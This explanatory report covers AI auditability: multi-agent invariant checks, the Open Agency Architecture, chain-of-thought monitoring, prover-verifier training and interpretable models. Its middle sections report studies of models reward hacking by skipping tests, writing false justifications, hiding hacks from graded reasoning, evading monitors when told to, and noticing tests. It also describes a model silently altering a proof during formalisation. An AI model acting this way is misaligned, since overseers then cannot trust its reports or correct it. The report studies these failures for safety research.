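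Gao and colleagues hope to avoid the problem of scale by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. They suggest building sparse counterparts for only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, which would need less computing power. This seems the most useful direction for auditing, but it depends on having examples of the behaviour. A sparse counterpart that matches the dense model on every example could still lack the mechanism that produces a hidden aim under conditions the examples don't cover.

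### Agents that propose and a ledger that records

The same difficulty of combining parts arises in systems made of several AI agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each can see only its own accounts. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if both agents buy at the same time, they spend $105,000. An auditor who examined each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

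In Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose actions. A human expert first writes an ontology, a formal description of the things, processes and rules in some area of work. A language model uses it to draft the agents' roles and a list of invariants (conditions that must always hold, such as the spending limit). When the system runs, each agent sees only the records it needs for its role and sends its proposals to a central program called the meta-agent, which has access to all the records and needs no language model. The meta-agent checks the invariants and makes the proposed change only if all of them would still hold. It then adds one entry to a ledger, a log from which nothing is ever removed.

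Sterling developed the system for the billing rules of AHCCCS, a public health programme in Arizona. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive drug test is eligible for three detailed tests in 90 days, but a patient with a positive result in the last 30 days is eligible for only one every seven days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. A billing agent with old records would predict that the programme will pay, since this is only the second test of three. But the positive screening result has moved the patient into the stricter group, so the programme will not pay for a second detailed test three days after the first. The meta-agent has both the new result and the billing history, so it can reject the proposal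 and record the rule that the claim would have broken.

Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose, even if they are mistaken, manipulated or deliberately hostile. This is because only the meta-agent can change the records, and it never makes a change that would break an invariant. A second theorem shows that every decision by the meta-agent produces exactly one ledger entry, that nothing else produces entries, and that no entry changes afterwards.

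These guarantees apply to a mathematical description of the program. Sterling warns that real software has bugs, and recommends separate monitoring for the behaviour that the proof excludes. The proof also assumes that the invariants express the right policy, so if the expert forgets a rule, the system will enforce an incomplete list. Other software, which the proof doesn't cover, has to enter outside facts into the records correctly. Human supervisors can also approve changes that break an invariant, so the guarantee restricts the agents more than the people in charge of them. The arrangement fails if an agent can act by other means, such as its own bank login.

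The design limits capability mainly by restricting the kind of work the system can do. Experts must be able to describe the work in fixed categories and rules, and a simple program must be able to check each proposal. Sterling gives an example from computer security where this is hard, because a human expert has to judge whether each reported vulnerability is genuine. He suggests that the design might save time where checking is easy, because a quick check would replace a second decision by a language model, but he leaves the analysis of speed to a later paper.

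Agentic Redux partly answers the objection that a system built from readable parts can still be unreadable as a whole. An auditor does not have to understand how the agents think if every action that matters must pass one simple check. To test a claim such as "the agents never exceeded the budget", the auditor can examine the check, the ledger and possible ways around them. But like any log of actions, the ledger does not show why an agent made a proposal, so an agent with a hidden aim could pursue it for years through purchases within the budget.

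### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as Davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture, which would extend this kind of check from a budget to the physical world. According to Kolly and Segerie, whose explanation of the plan he proofread, it is based on the assumption that people will not be able to reverse-engineer an arbitrary trained model. On this view, it would be easier to build an understandable model of the world step by step and prove that an AI system's plans are safe within that model.

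The plan has four main parts. The first is the world model. Advanced language models would translate existing scientific knowledge into a formal language, and people would check the result line by line. The world model would work at several scales, so it would include chemistry when a robot is doing a chemical experiment, for example, but not otherwise. Because scientists disagree and some uncertainties have no reliable probability, it would be a collection of models. The second part is the specification, a formal list of what the system must achieve and what it must not do. Most items would be prohibitions, such as a ban on raising anyone's risk of death. Davidad argues for prohibitions on the grounds that preventing harm can be simpler than understanding everything people value. For example, a system can protect someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding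 music.

In the third part, developers train an AI system inside the world model, and a verifier tries to prove that its policy (its rule for choosing actions) meets the specification. Put simply, it has to show that

P(harm | policy, m) ≤ δ for every model m in the collection

where δ is the highest risk that people will accept. If three models put the risk from a policy at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, the proof can promise only 2%. This is stricter than averaging the three, and it means that nobody has to decide how likely each model is to be right. It also changes the claim under audit. The verifier does not have to find out whether the system has a hidden aim, because the proof would limit the harm from its actions whatever its aims were.

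The fourth part is a bargain among the stakeholders. Several policies may pass the verifier and benefit different people. A program would calculate how much each stakeholder could expect to gain from each policy, and a bargaining rule would select one. Suppose that one policy gives two countries gains of 9 and 1, while another gives them 5 and 4. Adding the gains favours the first policy, by 10 to 9. A rule from the mathematician John Nash multiplies them instead and favours the second, by 20 to 9. The result therefore depends on the rule. It also depends on who counts as a stakeholder, and Kolly and Segerie ask whether the parties should be countries, religions, companies or generations, and how much weight each should have. The parties would have to agree on these terms themselves before a program could calculate the bargain.

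People would also examine the chosen policy with ordinary safety methods, including interpretability, before deploying it. The system would then run for a limited time, perhaps a week, after which they could withdraw it and start again.

Davidad has since carried the idea into Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. In March 2024 he wrote that his thesis for the programme had largely superseded the early draft of the plan. He also stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

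The original plan would be an enormous undertaking. Davidad has called the world model one of humanity's most significant science projects, though he expects it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie think that the leading AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while others completed the work. If so, rivals would need to reach a difficult agreement before they could build an architecture that some hope will help them cooperate. Verification would also have to improve greatly. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could handle networks of about a hundred units in 2017 and a million in 2022, but when they wrote, verifiers could handle systems that learn by trial and error only in simple environments.

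The most serious objection is that a proof about a model of the world holds only for that model. If the collection of models leaves out a way an action could cause harm, the verifier can prove that a dangerous policy is safe without making any mistake. Training could make this worse, because a system that searches for high-scoring policies may find the places where the model is wrong. Davidad once made a similar objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's ideas, but he now thinks people can plausibly build good enough models. Using many models gives some protection, since a policy has to be safe in the worst of them. Davidad also argues that if one of the plan's assumptions fails, people will notice before they use the system, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That may be true if the verifier never finds a proof, but it is less convincing if the models omit a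 fact about the world, because the proof would succeed and nothing would show that anything was wrong.

The objection is much weaker when the relevant part of the world is small. The model behind a spending limit contains little more than accounts and prices, and an accountant can check whether they are correct. A model of the whole world would need reviewers from many sciences who also understood the mathematics that holds it together. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop that mathematics, estimated that only three people fully understood it, according to Kolly and Segerie. If so, nearly everyone who relied on the proof, including the governments in the bargain, would have to take its premises on trust.

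## Reasoning written in words that people can check

Readable layers, sparse weights and formal world models all require developers to build their systems differently. Many language models already write a chain of thought in ordinary words, which an auditor with access can read immediately. AI companies read it too, mostly with automated systems. In the usual arrangement, a second AI system, called a monitor, reviews an agent's actions and the text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety that developers' decisions could destroy.

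Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails its tests. It changes one line in a settings file, and the tests pass. The log of its actions records the change, but a reader may not be able to tell whether the agent fixed the fault or made the tests skip it. Skipping it would be reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task. If the agent wrote beforehand that the real repair was difficult and that it would switch off the failing test, the reader knows why it made the change. A ledger of actions, like the one in Agentic Redux, cannot provide that explanation.

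One reason to expect such a sentence in the text is that the model may need to write it. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out between one fragment of text and the next, so it has to write out intermediate steps for a longer calculation or plan.

The other reason is that a model gains nothing directly by leaving a bad intention out of its written reasoning if training scores only the result of that reasoning, as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026). OpenAI has therefore tried not to grade chains of thought. It also hid them from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make them presentable and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on them. As a result, an outside auditor can't see the full text unless the company provides it.

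Neither reason guarantees a complete record. A model can leave out whatever it can work out between fragments, and Pachocki accepts that harmful tendencies may never appear in the record if they do not depend on written reasoning.

### Readable, faithful and useful

A chain of thought is readable if a person can follow it. It is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that determined the answer. It is useful for predicting behaviour if people who read it are better at detecting or foreseeing what the model does than people who see only the model's actions.

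A model's written reasoning can be readable without being faithful to how the model produced its answer. For example, a model that memorized 17 × 24 = 408 during training can still write out a multiplication that played no part in producing the answer. Reasoning in a private shorthand could be faithful but unreadable. Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful, because an agent that gives a false excuse for opening the payroll file still tells readers that it will open the file.

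In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought by adding hints to test questions, according to the Brazilian magazine *Exame* (*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

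These percentages probably make the written reasoning look less faithful than it is. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can influence the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A model can also follow a hint without a long calculation, so these results are weak evidence about tasks it can only do by writing out its steps. The invented justifications are more worrying, because they would mislead a reader who believed them.

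AISI measured usefulness more directly, in a simulated security exercise. It used GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, to monitor logs in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible account of an action may have persuaded the monitor not to investigate it, or models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

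OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of logs or explain the result, so the result is not enough to conclude that reading the reasoning generally makes monitoring worse. A monitor that missed more violations might also raise fewer false alarms. Other researchers, whose work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, found cases where the chain of thought revealed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. An auditor therefore has to measure both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, with and without the chain of thought, for the particular monitor and kind of misbehaviour.

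A model's written reasoning can also show that it suspects it is being tested. In November 2026 OpenAI searched the reasoning of six models for statements of this suspicion. Exame reports rates between 57% and 83.7% in one test, depending on the model, and between 4.6% and 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An auditor who saw only good behaviour in that test might not realise how often the model had recognised that it was being tested. But a model can also have the suspicion without writing it down, so the absence of such statements is much weaker evidence than their presence.

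### Prover-verifier games

Before monitoring became the main use of written reasoning, OpenAI researchers tried to train a model to write solutions that others could check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this work, which used models from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics. The paper calls a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct. This is a stricter requirement than readability, but it does not require faithfulness, so the solution need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

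The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They could reliably judge solutions the model wrote before this training, but they were slower and made more mistakes with those it wrote afterwards. They had the most trouble with problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

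To keep the solutions legible, the researchers alternated between training two models:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, on correct and incorrect solutions to predict which were correct.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. As a "helpful" prover it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it had to write incorrect solutions that convinced it.
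3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, started again with a fresh verifier and prover, and repeated the process for several rounds.

The most effective reward compared the verifier's score for a solution with the average for the same problem and role. A helpful prover whose solution scored 0.6 above average received 0.6 if the solution was correct and −0.6 if it was wrong. The signs were reversed for the sneaky prover. Any solution that did not score above average received −1, whether or not it was correct. The prover therefore had to convince the verifier before correctness affected its reward. The more obvious approach, which put correctness first, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it led the two roles to develop such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

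Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. The contractors also took less time to judge the helpful prover's solutions and judged them more accurately, although nobody had trained it to satisfy humans. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the model before training and substantially more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

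They also acknowledge that they may have overestimated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. A developer could let one model reason in any form and train another to turn the result into a clear proof. That might recover the lost accuracy, but the rewritten proof would no longer be a record of how the model reached its answer. It could still show that the answer was right, but an auditor looking for a hidden aim needs to know how the model reached it.

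The method also depended on the difference in size between the models. It worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to check. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest that worked, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were also hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out poor settings as the cause of this failure, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the task. This matters if people have to check models far more capable than themselves.

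The experiment used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for whether a model has a hidden aim, so the same training could not directly make a model's account of its aims checkable.

### When training grades the reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues warned that training a chain of thought to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions. Google has since published some evidence of this in the safety card (a document about risks and tests) for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the process that set the rewards could see the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

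Signs of reward hacking in the solutions also rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with it became 61% less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from grading, the model wrote about its hacks at roughly the same rate throughout, so grading the reasoning probably caused the decline. The comparison does not show how much grading a developer can do before the damage becomes serious.

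OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It said that enough training pressure on chains of thought would probably do harm, and it kept its policy of trying to avoid such pressure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds the evidence less reassuring. OpenAI had compared the grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning, and found no difference it could distinguish from zero in the cases it examined. Redwood Research replies that training is so extensive that a difference too small to detect this way could still teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning.

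Redwood's objection seems statistically sound, though it shows only that damage was possible. Auditors should ask for training records as well as chains of thought. A company can claim in good faith that it never graded the reasoning and be wrong, and an outsider with only the finished model would find the mistake very hard to detect.

### Why the record is becoming less complete

Even if a developer never grades the reasoning, other changes can make it less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines several stages of development using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model performs without a chain of thought. A model that can do more without one has less need to write its reasoning down. The second is controllability, or how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. The more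 control it has, the less a reader can assume that the text shows its reasoning as it happened.

The study links each proxy to different parts of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it still is afterward about the next fragment. Models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, as do models with some changes to their architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts). Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models.

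OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. They measure abilities, and a model that could act without writing down its plans may still write them down. The researchers still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. The forecast is credible partly because two of these causes, better pretraining and more reinforcement learning, are also among the main ways to make models more capable, so a developer could not avoid them as easily as it could stop grading the text.

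AISI has measured a sharp change in the first proxy. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. The argument that serious planning has to appear in the text is therefore weaker for Astra than for those earlier models. The test covered only mathematics, so it does not show that Astra could silently work out a deception that would take a person 40 minutes to plan. If the company in the opening case offered clean chains of thought as evidence that its model had no hidden aim, the regulator would still have to ask how much the model could plan without writing it down.

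OpenAI reported the same trend when it released Astra in September 2026. Its documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The news site Forkast reports that the controllability score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In some tests that instructed it to avoid detection by OpenAI's monitors, Astra did so. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests, according to OpenAI findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

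A model that can avoid a monitor when told to may not do so unprompted. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests that gave such instructions, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Astra may therefore behave better than Sol while offering less evidence of its good behaviour. This is awkward for a relying party, which has to judge the behaviour from that evidence.

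OpenAI and its critics partly disagree about why monitorability fell. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, reports that OpenAI attributed the fall to greater capability, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or to recurrent depth. Recurrent depth is a design that lets a network run the same layers repeatedly before it writes. The commentary objects that OpenAI overlooked changes in the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without writing, but this does not show that recurrent depth caused the fall in Astra.

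Capability is probably not the whole explanation. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had a higher controllability score than any current model in October 2026, and that even weaker Gemini models tended to score above OpenAI's. This suggests that developers' choices also matter, which leaves some hope of slowing the decline.

Pachocki names another cause that the two proxies do not capture. Agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the private reasoning separate from text that training rewards. He hopes to combine the written record with monitors that read a network's activations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he has also proposed that companies agree on limits to development until monitoring improves.

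*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's overall assessment that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that monitors can also use a system's actions and outputs. An agent that reveals less in its reasoning may still leave clear traces in a bank's payment records.

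### The computing cost of written reasoning

Monitoring takes compute even when the reasoning is informative, because another model has to read it. OpenAI added monitoring to all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost".

Because better pretraining is linked to silent reasoning, a developer could instead use a smaller model, which usually has higher perplexity, and devote more computing power to longer written reasoning. If the smaller model reached the same answers as a larger one, more of the reasoning might be written out. The computation needed can be estimated roughly, because a standard network performs about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, for each fragment of text it reads or writes.

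Suppose a model with one trillion weights writes 1,000 fragments to solve a problem, and a model with 200 billion weights needs 10,000 fragments to solve it equally well. A monitor with 100 billion weights reads everything both models write.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments written | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations to write them | 2,000 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| Operations to monitor them | 200 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
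| Total | 2,200 trillion | 6,000 trillion |

In this invented case, the developer gets ten times as much text for about 2.7 times the computing power. Without the monitor, the ratio would be 2, so ignoring the monitor's reading understates the computing power needed. The user would probably also wait longer, since each model writes its text one fragment at a time. The estimate leaves out the extra work of referring back to a long text, which would further weaken the case for the smaller model.

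More text is worth generating only if it contains more evidence, and there is some reason to think it would. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than earlier ones but still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网科技 reports. But a long text can also make the one important sentence hard to find, and the model might fill the space with repetition. Making a highly capable model write more would not be enough either. The Stack reports that OpenAI found Astra less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths.

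An auditor could test whether a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning is easier to monitor than a larger one by planting the same kinds of misbehaviour in both and comparing how often a monitor caught them, at the same rate of false alarms. If the monitor caught more in the smaller model, a company could decide whether the improvement was worth the extra computing power. The smaller model would not be an option for problems it cannot solve however long it writes, and these may include the work people most want a record of.

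## Whether auditability must cost capability

Auditability can require a developer to give up accuracy, computing power, or time. A model that people can read may give more wrong answers than a complex one. Matching the complex model's accuracy may take far more computing power, as it did for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Waiting for someone to check every output takes time and means giving up any work that nobody can check. Developers can often trade one of these losses for another, so a study must measure computing power and experts' hours as well as accuracy to show that auditability requires no sacrifice.

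### Decisions where a simple model does as well

For many important decisions, using an interpretable model may not reduce accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent things people understand, such as age or income. She argues that once experts have prepared such data well, short lists of rules and other simple models often predict about as accurately as neural networks.

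Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a program used by US courts. Its formula is secret, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending equally well. A defendant could check these rules against her own record. The rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of items wrongly and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one mistake, compared with about 2% of forms with two items.

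Readable models can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model may notice errors in its data. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple ones. This supports her view that comparing algorithms on fixed data is a poor guide to practice. But the approach also took work from experts, who had to clean the data and choose meaningful features.

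A mathematical argument helps explain why simple models so often do well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data falls below a chosen threshold.

If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and the threshold is 31%, the set of good models includes every model with an error below 31%. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large set of good models contains simpler ones. The good models are like a circle drawn on squared paper, and the simple models are like the points where the lines cross. A small circle may contain none of these points, but a large enough circle must contain at least one, wherever it is drawn.

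*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces large Rashomon sets to noise, the part of an outcome that the data cannot predict. For example, whether someone is arrested again depends partly on events that no court form records. Even an excellent model therefore has little advantage over a rough one, and many different rules reach about the same accuracy. To check for this, *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests training several very different types of model. If they perform alike, a simple model may well be as accurate. The test is easy to run, but it only suggests that such a model exists and does not find it. "Simple" here means belonging to a simpler mathematical class, so a person may still be unable to read the model.

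### Why language models may be different

These arguments are much weaker for large language models. A single fragment of text is much less informative to such a model than an applicant's income is to a bank. Different types of model also differ in performance, because no short list of rules can hold a conversation or write a working program. Several companies have language models of similar ability, but all of them are large neural networks, so their similarity is no reason to expect a simpler model to match them. In a task such as proving a theorem, the right answer does not depend on chance, so noise is no reason to expect many good models.

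Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, though she had not found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Much of the data in those fields comes in tables, so her experience is weak evidence about general-purpose language models, but it is relevant to deciding when to use them. A bank could have a language model read each applicant's letter and answer ten yes-or-no questions about it, then apply a short scoring rule to the answers. An auditor could read the rule and compare the answers with the letter. The bank would lose any useful information the ten questions missed, but it could measure that loss before deciding whether to use this method.

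### A price that mathematicians can prove

Clustering, which sorts points into k groups, is a task in which requiring readability provably limits how good the result can be. Suppose a shop describes its customers by age, spending and distance from the store. In the k-medians version, the program chooses k centres and assigns each customer to one of them, aiming to minimize the total distance between customers and their centres. The best groups by this measure may have slanted boundaries that combine all three features. An explainable clustering has to use a small tree of yes-or-no threshold questions instead, such as "Is the customer under 40?", with one endpoint for each group. A tree for ten groups has only nine questions, however many features the data contain.

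Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, prove that some tree always satisfies

cost of the tree ≤ (1 + H(k − 1)) × cost of the best unrestricted clustering

where H(n) is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For ten groups, H(9) is about 2.83, so the tree need never cost more than about 3.83 times as much. The limit rises slowly, to about 6.2 for 100 groups.

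The harmonic sum comes from a simple method for building the tree. The program starts with an unrestricted clustering and picks thresholds at random from those that separate its centres, until every centre is alone. In a bad case, a customer is 1 unit from the nearest centre and about 1,000 units from each of nine others, all in different directions. The first threshold has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of separating the customer from the near centre, which would add about 1,000 units to the customer's distance, so it adds about 1/9 of a unit on average. Otherwise, the threshold removes one of the distant centres, and with eight left, the next threshold adds about 1/8 on average. Over all the thresholds, the average additions sum to about 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1, or H(9), on top of the original distance of 1.

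Gupta and colleagues also show that no method could do much better in the worst case when k is large, because for some data every tree gives a total distance between points and their cluster centers about ln k times the minimum (ln is the natural logarithm). With ten groups, the increase can be much smaller than the worst-case factor of 3.83. If the shop's customers fall into ten clearly separate age groups, nine age thresholds may not increase the total distance at all. Gupta and colleagues remark that practical data often allow good explainable clusterings.

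The price also depends on how the shop measures cost. In k-means, which squares the distances, the worst-case price grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, k. Even when a good tree exists, it may be infeasible to find. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, no efficient method can guarantee a tree that costs less than about (ln k)/2 times as much as the cheapest tree. These results usefully qualify Rudin's argument by showing that readability can make the groupings unavoidably worse even when every feature is meaningful, though she denies only that this always happens.

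### Checking an answer without understanding the system

Many people predict that the most capable AI systems will find answers that have no short explanation a human could follow. OpenAI's mathematical work provides an early test. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

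People can check a Lean proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. They confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, and then software accepts or rejects the proof. The theorem would still be true if the model had a hidden aim. The check also doesn't require a weaker model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's statement that, for its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalisation and verification. Making the answer checkable added about a fifth to the time.

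Results without this check are riskier to use. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error a day after the October release and announced revisions to 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have delayed more than half of the main results. OpenAI has accepted such a delay for a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, it is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

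Some of the published papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. This is weak evidence that the results have no short explanation, because the papers may be badly written, and mathematicians often simplify a proof years after its discovery. The prediction is still plausible for some results. The four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, has had a computer-assisted proof since 1976, and nobody has found a short proof.

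A Lean proof may not confirm the explanation that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think the original proof was sound.

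Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimate requires five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis's group does not claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician can therefore rely on the theorem but has to check the written argument separately.

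Claims about the system itself are harder to settle, because even correct proofs would not show how the model had worked or what it would do next. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, answered that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate its results. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families of results, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company has disclosed neither the prompts nor the model's name.

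Checking answers is therefore a good substitute for auditing the system when each answer can be tested before anyone relies on it. Proofs can be tested this way, as can delivery schedules that must satisfy a list of constraints. Most medical or political advice cannot, because its consequences may take years to appear. The regulator in the opening case has a further difficulty, since it must approve the model before the model has produced most of its answers.

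### Who pays and who benefits

Even if an auditable model is just as accurate, a company may have good reason to avoid it. Rudin points out that a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers used a simple model instead, and that it has no clear business model for selling three transparent rules. Defendants would benefit if they could check those rules, but they don't choose the program or pay for it. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this obstacle.

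The problem is worse if auditability also reduces capability. Suppose an auditable design costs each of two AI companies $10 million a year. A company that adopts it gains $6 million from fewer faults and easier sales, and its rival also gains $6 million because customers trust all AI products more. A company that adopts the design alone therefore loses $4 million, but if both adopt it, each gains $2 million. Each company is still $4 million better off without the design, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it. If the public would also benefit from the design, more is lost when neither company adopts it, but their choices stay the same.

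Buyers could change it by paying at least $4 million more for the auditable product. They are most likely to do so if they bear the losses from faults and can tell which products are auditable. Mathematicians have some of this power because they can refuse to accept a result. Lee describes OpenAI's Lean proofs as a way to encourage confidence in its work, but Engadget reports that OpenAI withheld its prompts even though its advisory group had recommended publishing them. For a program like COMPAS, courts could pay a firm once to develop and maintain a simple model instead of paying for each prediction. The firm would then not need a secret formula to earn money.

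Insurers could have the same effect if developers were liable for the harm their systems caused. If an auditable design reduced the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1%, the expected annual loss would fall by $5 million, and an insurer could cut the premium by enough to cover the missing $4 million. The insurer would need evidence that the design reduced losses, which is hard to get when serious accidents are rare. The premium would also exclude any harm beyond what the policy covered or the developer could be made to pay.

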